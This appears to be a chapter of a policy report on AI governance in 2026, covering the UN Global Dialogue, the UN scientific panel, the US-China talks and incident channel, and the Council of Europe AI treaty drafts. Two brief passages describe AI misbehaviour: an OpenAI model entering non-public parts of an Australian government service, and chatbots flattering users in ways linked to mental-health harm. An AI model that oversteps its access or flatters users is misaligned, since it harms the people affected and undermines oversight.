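Sources differ on how many people and countries took part. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from the civil-society digital policy project CADE, reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 other organisations. The UN's page for the 2027 session also lists 163 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, reports more than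 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states and links to the UN's FAQ. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports over 4,200 people and more than 170 countries.

| Source | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, reporting on the co-chairs' summary | More than 3,000 | 163 |
| UN page for 2027 | Not given | 163 |
| EJIL: Talk!, linking to the UN's FAQ | More than 4,200 | Nearly 170 |
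| EEAS | Over 4,200 | More than 170 |

The higher figures may count people who registered and the lower ones people who attended, but none of these sources explains the difference. Depending on the count, about 20 to 30 of the UN's 193 members sent nobody. All 193 were invited, but Tanner and colleagues incorrectly describe them all as sitting at the same table.

Richardson, who attended for an interfaith group, calls the Dialogue "a closed meeting" for people the organisers had vetted beforehand (*The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). Global Partners Digital rates it "partly open". Outsiders also had to travel to Geneva. The lawyer who reported back from the human rights session named two people who had missed it because of visa refusals. She said that an African participant typically spent €2,500 to attend while some others had paid €200, but gave no source for the amounts. The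 2027 session will be in New York, so American visa decisions will matter instead of Swiss ones.

### The United States in Geneva

The United States made its position clear well before July. In February Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the New Delhi summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In June a State Department official repeated US opposition to global standards but saw some value in coordinating on "real-world harms", according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

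The United States took part at working level, although Aneja and Gupta write of its "absence". Germany, Britain, Singapore and many other countries sent ministers, while the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office. She spoke about adoption and economic growth, and argued that voluntary cooperation with industry was the only approach to AI security that could keep up with the technology. She said that industry is aware of where AI is heading in a way that "Government is not". She hoped that spreading American AI would become an occasion for bilateral diplomacy. She does not mention the UN or its scientific panel in the transcript, and her time ran out while she was inviting others to join the United States.

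The low level of US representation limits what the Dialogue can achieve, since most frontier AI companies are American. But the US presence also supports the case for a forum that doesn't negotiate a text. The US government had just "totally" rejected global governance, yet it still sent someone to listen and speak, which it might not have done if the meeting had ended with a vote.

### Human rights in the national statements

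The meeting adopted no joint position, so the best evidence of what governments think is their individual statements. Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns read these for EJIL: Talk! to see whether governments shared a view of the problem. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Türkiye, Japan, a group of states promoting AI capacity-building, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law.

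They conclude that the need for an approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions". That is probably true, but the statements are weaker evidence for it than they look. Speakers had only a few minutes each and could leave out a phrase without opposing it, as Japan's place on the list suggests. Uruguay itself belongs to the Group of 77. So do Indonesia, India and Mozambique, whose ministers all endorsed human rights when they spoke for their own countries on the second afternoon. Indonesia's minister said that rights, privacy and human oversight "must remain at the heart of AI governance".

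The bloc may therefore be silent because of how it writes its statements. More than 130 governments have to accept the wording, and the easiest way to handle a subject some of them dislike is to omit it. If so, much of the divide lies within the developing world, and the bloc's joint statement conceals it.

Ayalew and his co-authors found more agreement on access to AI technology and the ability to set conditions for that access. They think this subject suits the UN and could produce commitments. The speeches partly support this view. Pakistan, Senegal and Zimbabwe all backed the secretary-general's idea of a global fund for AI, but none said who would pay into it.

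Governments' positions on binding rules varied widely. Austria's representative said that voluntary guidelines were not enough and the world needed a binding framework. Bahrain announced exploratory work on a possible global AI treaty. India's minister called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", although it has no power to make decisions.

### What the co-chairs concluded

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies, lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

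- AI holds great promise for development but has wide-ranging effects on society, so countries must weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
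- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, is a distinctive place to bring existing efforts together.

Governments are unlikely to object to the first two. The third goes further than the national statements support, unless it rests mainly on the protection of children, which speakers as different as Iraq, Pakistan and the United States all mentioned. The fourth describes a convergence that does not include the country that matters most. Two ambassadors can describe a view as increasingly common even when several governments have not expressed it. In a negotiation, those governments would have had to accept the sentence or strike it out.

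*Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a paper from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, quotes the co-chairs as saying that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These disagreements cover most of the questions that a working system would have to answer.

### The scientific panel

Resolution 79/325 also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which must present a report at each session of the Dialogue. The panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and does no experiments of its own. The UN chose its 40 members, who come from all five UN regions, after a search across 140 countries. Under rules set out in the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, members serve for three years in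 a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, of the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate.

Their preliminary report, which they presented in Geneva on 6 July, covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on children and democracy. Tanner and colleagues highlight its finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China about 15%, and everyone else about 10%. They also note that the report documents links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health. It estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind.

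That last estimate is awkward for a forum that meets once a year. The Geneva and New York sessions are ten months apart. At the panel's rate, the software tasks agents can handle would become roughly 2.7 to 5.7 times as long in that time. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, raised a similar concern on the closing panel, choosing "urgency" as the word he hoped delegates would take to New York.

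The report describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence to act but may not have clear evidence until it is too late. The co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, because they thought this would politicise the panel's work. The choice makes it easier for governments with opposite policies to accept the same facts, and gives them less reason to interfere with the panel. But a minister who accepts every finding still has no list of options, and the Dialogue, which might have supplied one, did not. One of the shorter briefs that the panel is preparing may help, since it will look at how well different governance instruments work.

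Not everyone accepts that the panel is independent. On 8 July Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three co-authors published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence* in Tech Policy Press. The dispute involves at least two separate issues. The first is whether governments or companies influence the members. The rules on personal capacity and disclosure address this, but disclosing a conflict does not remove it, and governments designed the process that selected the members. The second is whether readers can verify the panel's independence. A panel may be free of pressure and still fail to show how it chose its evidence or dealt with its members' interests.

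Refusing to make recommendations does not settle either issue, because people can also exert influence by choosing which findings to emphasise. The panel has some protection because no single government or company could easily capture 40 people drawn from every region.

### Universality and its price

The UN's main argument for the Dialogue is that everyone is invited. Guy Ryder, the UN's under-secretary-general for policy, said in Geneva that it had one unparalleled advantage, "the legitimacy of its universality". Groups such as the G7 and the OECD write principles for their own members, and most countries have no vote in either. At the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one participant thought that Geneva had given governments in the Global South their first real chance to shape AI governance.

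Other attendees found the discussion abstract. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), which is sympathetic to the Dialogue, concedes that the UN's large membership is both the source of its legitimacy and its biggest problem, because so many countries struggle to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

Suppose each government has a 1% chance of objecting to a particular sentence, independently of the others, and one objection is enough to remove it. The sentence would survive about 75% of the time among the 28 countries of the Bletchley summit, but only about 14% of the time among the UN's 193 members. Real governments object in blocs, which narrows the difference but does not eliminate it.

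This explains bland treaties and declarations better than it explains the Geneva summary, which no government could veto. The co-chairs could have written something much bolder, but they held back, presumably because they needed governments to keep supporting the process or because the speeches were bland to begin with.

Aneja and Gupta make a different criticism, that participants in the Dialogue seldom identified who is responsible for the harms they discussed. They argue that another forum adds little because researchers have already documented many of these harms. They want the UN to move towards mandatory disclosure by AI companies and enforceable red lines. But they acknowledge that the UN lacks enforcement authority, and the governments that could grant it include the one that sent an adviser to Geneva.

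A more modest role for the UN would be to coordinate what others do. One participant in the private discussion compared it to the conductor of an orchestra. There is much to coordinate even among the UN's own agencies. At the Dialogue they relaunched an online directory of their AI projects, and a UNESCO official reported that only 87 of 623 initiatives involved more than one UN body.

### New York and after

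The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because they must hold "intergovernmental consultations to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place the review in May, alongside the Dialogue, while the Center on International Cooperation dates it to September 2027. The later date is more likely, since Global Partners Digital also expects the review during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which starts in September.

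The word "agree" means that governments will have to settle on shared wording, which they avoided in Geneva. Because the consultations are "intergovernmental", companies and campaigners may again be excluded when it matters. The United States will also have to decide whether to join the exercise, object to it or ignore it.

The UN's website describes the Dialogue as a yearly event, but the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more meeting. The scientific panel's mandate runs for three years. Unless governments extend the Dialogue, perhaps at the review in 2027, the panel will have no Dialogue at which to present its 2028 report.

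## Closed talks between the United States and China

The United States sent only an adviser to the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, but President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping three times between May and November that year, and AI came up each time. Almost everything the public knows about these talks, and about the earlier ones under President Joe Biden, comes from readouts and interviews with officials, and the two sides' accounts often differ.

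| Meeting | Led for the US | Led for China | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra (White House), Seth Center (State Department) | Yang Tao (foreign ministry) | Why no second round followed |
| Lima, 16 Nov 2024 | President Biden | President Xi | What counts as human control |
| Beijing, 13–15 May 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | What the planned safety "protocol" would contain |
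| New York, 20 Sept 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice-Premier He Lifeng | What the delegations discussed about AI beyond an incident channel |
| Washington, 23–25 Sept 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | Which incidents count, and who handles alerts |
| Shenzhen, 19 Nov 2026 | President Trump | President Xi | Whether both leaders accepted the same limit on military AI |

### Geneva and Lima

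In California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. A Hong Kong newspaper had reported a few days earlier that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and armed drones, but they announced no such pledge.

Those officials met for one day in Geneva. Chhabra handled technology at the National Security Council, and Center was the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, and brought officials from several technology and planning agencies. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that they would not discuss joint research on frontier AI or negotiate over their export controls. That left the two sides to discuss how each viewed the risks of AI and managed them at home.

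Both governments called the talks constructive afterwards, but neither announced an agreement. The United States said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China said it had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry.

After the Lima meeting, both governments reported in nearly identical words that Biden and Xi had affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

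The nuclear sentence is the most specific statement on AI that both governments have published, but it covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the software that informs the decision. If a warning system falsely reported that missiles would land in ten minutes, and a president ordered a strike, a human would still have made the decision. The leaders did not define human control or arrange any way to check it. The promise also required little of either government, since neither is known to have wanted a machine to make this decision.

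China still had some reason to withhold the pledge. It had suspended arms-control talks with the United States that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The United States, Britain and France had publicly made a similar pledge in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China did so only after private talks between leaders. This is some evidence that privacy helps, but the idea had been public for two years by then.

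### Why the first channel lapsed

Nobody announced the end of the Geneva talks. The two governments were still discussing a second round in August 2024, but it never happened.

The change of president only partly explains why there was no other meeting after Geneva. Chhabra and Center left with the Biden administration in January 2025, and within months a tariff war dominated the relationship. But Biden was still in office for eight months after Geneva, which was plenty of time to meet again.

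Neither government has published its reasons, but the two delegations seem to have wanted different things. The Americans came to discuss risks and had ruled out bargaining over chips, which mattered a great deal to the Chinese. Washington tightened its chip controls again in December 2024, which gave Beijing even less reason to return.

The talks also had no set schedule and no permanent staff. Like the risk thresholds that ministers promised at the Seoul summit, they depended on someone deciding to continue. Either government could let the talks lapse without openly refusing to meet, and few outsiders could complain because the meetings were closed.

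### Trade officials take over

AI returned to the US-China agenda through the trade talks. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng had negotiated over tariffs repeatedly during 2025, and by 2026 their talks were one of the few regular channels between the two governments.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Bessent announced that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they could have a "wholesome" dialogue because the United States was "in the lead".

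Specialists disagreed about how much this was worth. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from the Stanford forum DigiChina, analysed the "uncertain promise" of the channels the leaders had announced. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more optimistic and thought the meeting had helped move AI into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue.

Bessent's remark about being in the lead was probably aimed partly at Americans who dislike any cooperation with China. By presenting the talks as a product of American strength, it enlarged what Putnam calls the win-set, the range of agreements that would get enough support at home. It also implies that the United States might be less willing to talk if China caught up, when both countries might need the talks most.

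The next step was the eighth round of trade consultations, held in New York on 20 September. He led the Chinese team opposite Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the trade talks in general terms and, despite its headline, has only one sentence on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the commerce ministry's list of topics, which included tariff cuts, new councils on trade and investment, and the extension of an earlier trade arrangement. The ministry called the AI discussion the first "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". The Global Times headline is wrong without that qualification, because officials from the two countries had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024.

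The session apparently covered more than that one sentence suggests. Berkowitz reports that Bessent focused that weekend on creating a channel for AI incidents.

Moving the talks from diplomats to trade officials has several advantages. He Lifeng is a vice-premier and Bessent a cabinet secretary, so both outrank the officials who went to Geneva and can get a decision from their presidents more easily. They also meet often, which gives each side a chance to retaliate if the other breaks its word. And they can trade concessions across subjects, so a government that gains little from an AI agreement might still accept one in return for lower tariffs.

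But because the AI talks are linked to trade, a dispute over tariffs could stop them, much as the dispute over Taiwan stopped the arms control talks. Officials might also trade away a safety measure for farm exports, and nobody outside the closed meeting would know. Finance and trade ministries do not usually test AI models or command armed forces, so they will need other agencies to carry out much of what they agree. Neither government has said publicly which agencies those are.

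### The dialogue and the incident channel

At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced their main agreement, which was to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a communication channel for incidents. According to CBS News, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

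China reacted positively. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's praise covered AI development as well as safety. Trump was more ambivalent. He agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

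Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they ensure that human judgement prevails over the technology, and to be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. China's public summary did not list these areas, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out, so they are best read as the American agenda.

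Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but most of the work would happen before a leader picked up a receiver.

The same EconoTimes article mentions that, during an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. If a similar accident affected a Chinese ministry, someone at the company would have to notice it and tell the US government. An American official would then have to decide whether it was serious enough to report, and contact someone in Beijing with the authority to respond. That person would have to believe it was an accident. Public statements do not establish who would staff the channel, which incidents qualify or what should happen after an alert.

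These details determine whether the channel is useful. A low threshold would produce so many alerts that officials might ignore an important one, while a high one would exclude minor incidents that look like attacks. Governments also have a reason to stay silent, because an alert reveals to a rival what a model can do and how its developer lost control of it. But if they send a warning only after the other side has found the intrusion, it may look like an excuse.

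In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for reporting an incident and no common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could slow even those.

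### Two sets of readouts

The two official texts from September are short enough to compare word by word. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes both. The table below adds the other main results.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 2024: main complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions on China's AI industry |
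| Lima, 2024: nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them | The same |
| September 2026: name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| September 2026: next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| September 2026: channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, 2026: human role | In military decisions, according to Bessent | AI should remain "under human control", with no reference to the military |

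The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The term does not appear in Beijing's own text or in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting uses it once, when paraphrasing Trump, but uses "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks. China may have agreed that Americans could use the new name, or the White House may have overstated what Xi accepted.

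The difference is mostly branding, since both governments seem to mean AI in general. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability. If an official read the American text that way, the channel would cover very few incidents, or none, while the Chinese text could cover anything from a malfunctioning drone to a fraud committed with a chatbot. The two governments could settle this with a one-sentence definition, but they have not published one.

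"By" and "in" also differ slightly, because an October meeting would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the September discussion as the first.

### The human role in military decisions

On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

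- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- The technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These three rules would restrict different things. Suppose a commander sends out 200 drones, which then choose their own targets for six hours. This would break the first rule, because the drones make military decisions without a human. It might break the second, depending on whether sinking a ship counts as a major action. But it would satisfy the third, because a human launched the operation. The third rule would hardly restrict anyone, since governments do not normally start wars without a human involved.

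The Chinese account does not confirm any of them. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report carried by People's Daily Online, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The report does not describe this as an agreement. Xi's statement is closer to the general point about human judgement in Bessent's speech of 10 November than to a rule for armed forces.

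Relying too heavily on the English wording of a Chinese readout is risky. One English version said the leaders had established a "new vision" for the relationship. A few hours later, the version Xinhua published on the Chinese government's website called it a "new positioning". A broad phrase such as "under human control" could also be meant to include weapons.

However, China has confirmed a commitment of this kind before. After Lima, it published the sentence on nuclear weapons in almost the same words as the White House. Its silence after Shenzhen is therefore more informative than silence from a government that never published such things. Xi may have agreed to something vaguer than Bessent described, or he may have agreed but preferred not to be quoted. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting,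 neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin of Russia and issued a joint declaration, which Washington and Beijing both published. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) contains four short points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the International Criminal Court and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though a sentence on human control would have fitted well in the point on nuclear weapons.

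Russia may be the reason, since the declaration also needed its consent. But Putin raised AI at the meeting and offered to strengthen international cooperation on governing it, according to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026). Xi called for the three countries to set up mechanisms for crisis communication but did not mention AI in that context.

### Did the November round take place?

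There is no clear public evidence that a round of the dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would "advance" the dialogue, but two days before the meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the dialogue. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that a round had taken place.

The round may have been postponed, or officials may have met without announcing it. The governments could also count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, even if only a few minutes of it were about AI, because in September they had promised only an "exchange", without specifying who would take part, how long it would last or what it would produce. This was one of the few promises in the series with a date, and outsiders still can't tell whether the governments kept it.

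Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026), from the National Committee on US-China Relations (NCUSCR), also mentions this meeting. According to the Reuters report, the leaders are expected to deal with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce there, but the report does not mention AI. In Shenzhen, the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. That plan would be a natural place to set dates and name officials for the AI dialogue.

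### Did secrecy help?

Supporters of closed talks can argue that cooperating with China on AI safety is difficult in American politics. Trump has said that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China, so an American official who argued for a joint safety measure on a public webcast would have seemed to contradict him. Any company or senator who disliked the idea could also have objected before there was a deal to defend. In private, Bessent could find out what China would accept and then present the result as a sign of American leadership. The talks even continued in November during a scandal over alleged Chinese spying connected to the chip company Nvidia. China's foreign ministry called the allegations groundless, and Bessent said the leaders did not discuss them.

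The same administration had told an open summit in February that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That contrast fits the prediction that governments use closed talks to make concessions to a rival. But it does not show that secrecy made the difference, because the talks also involved only two governments, and China's AI programme is the one that worries the United States most. The United States might have made the same agreement with China in public and still have refused one at the UN.

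The public record also does not show either government making a concession. The two governments agreed to talk, to warn each other about events they have not defined, and perhaps to keep a human involved in decisions that humans already make. Nothing they have published requires either of them to stop or change anything.

China's main complaint in 2024 was about American restrictions, which have since tightened. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, which he called second-tier, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs could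 test the détente. Ng also describes warm words between the presidents and unresolved disputes over chips.

The new controls did not break any promise, because the two governments had not announced one about chips, but they show that the dialogue had not softened American policy on China's main complaint. Bessent sees no contradiction between the controls and the dialogue. He argues that American companies must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says are being used in cyberattacks, and that a rule about human involvement has nothing to do with competition. The United States and the Soviet Union held talks on reducing nuclear dangers while remaining nuclear rivals during the Cold War. China has less experience of such arrangements with Washington than the Soviet Union had.

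On balance, Lima is better evidence that closed talks can work than anything in 2026. It produced one clear sentence that both governments published and that anyone can quote back to them. The 2026 agreements may contain more than the public knows, such as an unpublished list of incidents or named contacts. If so, they could work without public scrutiny, because a government that later discovered an incident would know that the other had failed to warn it. But outsiders cannot tell whether the agreements contain anything like this, and officials on both sides benefit when people assume they do.

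The governments could publish more without opening the talks. American and Soviet officials negotiated their hotline in private in 1963, then published an agreement with a technical annex that specified the cable route and the equipment. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed, again in a public text, on which kinds of nuclear accident to report to each other immediately. A similar text for AI would need to define an incident, name the office that sends and receives alerts, and set a time limit for a first message. It could do this without revealing how either country tests its models.

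## Treaties drafted by governments

The United States and China have so far published only a few sentences of shared wording on AI, but larger groups of governments have written entire treaties. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024, and in July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization. Officials drafted much of the Framework Convention in private, but they left records that let outsiders follow individual clauses from one draft to the next. Far less is public about how governments wrote the Shanghai agreement.

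### The committee in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Countries on other continents can join some of its treaties, and several have joined its convention on cybercrime.

Between 2019 and 2021, an expert committee worked out what a treaty on AI might contain. Campaigners took part in all its meetings, according to Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). The committee concluded that the rules should cover both governments and companies.

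In 2022 a new committee began turning these ideas into a treaty. The International Chamber of Commerce's report for businesses, *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), lists as participants the 46 member states, six observer states including the United States, Canada and Japan, and bodies such as the EU and UNESCO. Companies, universities and campaign groups attended as observers. Australia, Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay also took part, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety*. Russia did not, because the Council of Europe had expelled it in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine.

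The chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, circulated a first text that June, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). It covered public and private actors and excluded only national defence. It also banned practices such as certain kinds of social scoring and public authorities' use of biometrics to infer people's emotions. Article 4 of the draft covers both sectors, although Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which accompanied the leaked draft in January 2023, describes it as covering only the public sector.

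### How the drafting moved behind closed doors

The committee's second meeting, in September 2022, changed who could take part. The list of decisions from the Council of Europe (2022) provides for a drafting group "composed of potential Parties", meaning the governments that might join, along with the EU. The official minutes, the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting* (2023), attribute the idea only to "some Delegations". ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the United States made the proposal with support from Canada and the United Kingdom, and that the committee never formally approved it, although the minutes presented it as a decision.

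The United States reportedly wanted to keep governments' positions from becoming public. Statewatch takes this from the news site Euractiv, whose anonymous sources also said that Washington had pressured the Council's secretariat, which wanted an American signature. Those sources are the only basis for the claim about pressure. Other governments probably wanted privacy too, since the minutes record that some delegations preferred to publish nothing about the draft until they had agreed on its main elements.

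Hickok and her co-authors suggest two further causes. They think the Council followed the precedent of its cybercrime convention, even though campaigners had since helped shape an update of its privacy convention. They also blame the European Commission, which wanted to finish the EU's own AI Act first and told EU delegates to slow down work on the treaty.

In January 2023 six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked the committee to let them join the drafting group or at least observe it. Four member states' delegations were sympathetic, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting* (2023). ICC reports that the UK and the EU then suggested keeping the group closed, and that the other countries agreed. Support for closed drafting therefore came from both sides of the treaty's main dispute, in which the EU later argued for covering companies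 and the UK argued against it.

The observers kept their seats in the plenary, which met before and after each drafting session. The chair promised to send them the new wording within days, with reasons for each change, and they could propose amendments until the next plenary. But they could no longer hear which government had asked for a change or what it had offered in return, and they could object only after the governments had reached a compromise. Sometimes they also had little time to object. De Capitani calculated in *The CoE Convention on AI* that they would have less than 24 hours to read the revised text at the final meeting in March 2024.

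Companies lost the same access. ICC, Meta and Microsoft had people at the January meeting, but none could join the drafting group. They may have had better private contacts with governments than the campaigners did, but the rule did not favour them.

The committee published its drafts from 2023 onwards, so the negotiation was not fully closed. Outsiders could see what had changed between drafts, but not the reasons for the changes.

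### Companies and national security in five versions

The chair rewrote the zero draft before the drafting group first met. The rewritten version, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is dated 6 January. After a first reading, he produced the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) in July. The *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) followed in December and showed competing proposals side by side.

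| Version | Private companies | Defence and national security |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered in the same clause as public authorities | Defence excluded; national security may limit certain individual rights |
| January 2023 | Still covered, with duties mainly in essential services such as health and employment | As before |
| July 2023 | Not mentioned; the draft covers any system that could interfere with human rights | States may rely on exceptions they already have under national and international law |
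| December 2023 | Three options, from equal coverage to "appropriate steps" | Defence excluded; four options on national security |
| Final, May 2024 | Each state must address the risks, and chooses how | Defence excluded; states need not apply the treaty to national security activities |

The final Article 3, which the Council of the European Union reproduces, requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, a party need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so.

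Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide who gets housing benefit, and a bank uses a similar one to decide who gets a loan. Every party must apply the treaty's principles to the city and to any contractor that runs the system for it. For the bank, each party can choose to apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". The same choice applies to companies that develop frontier AI. The treaty also mostly exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it has little bearing on how a company trains a new model.

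The national security clause is closest to the first of the December options, but looser. That option released states from the treaty only when they were protecting "essential" security interests, and only "if" they respected international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which makes respect for international law closer to an assumption than a condition.

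The final text also drops the outright bans and only requires governments to assess whether they need a ban or moratorium on uses they consider incompatible with human rights. The December draft still had an article on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment, but the final text omits it.

### Closed doors or reluctant states?

De Capitani says the treaty was constantly watered down from draft to draft, and he blames both the exclusion of civil society and the wish to have the United States join. He sits on the board of the European branch of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), one of the groups that lost access. Most of the evidence suggests that the reluctant states caused the weakening.

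The dates are the best reason to think so. In September 2022, with observers present, some delegations argued in the plenary that the treaty should focus mainly on the public sector. The bans were already missing from the contents list of the draft of 6 January 2023, five days before the meeting at which the closed group began work. The chair proposed the July clause that no longer mentioned private actors, and the committee had not yet discussed it.

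The United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK wanted a narrower treaty and threatened not to sign if it applied to companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). De Capitani names the same five states but wrongly says that none is a member of the Council of Europe, to which the UK belongs. A credible threat to leave works whether or not campaigners attend the negotiations. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also connects the treatment of public and private actors to the setting in which states negotiated.

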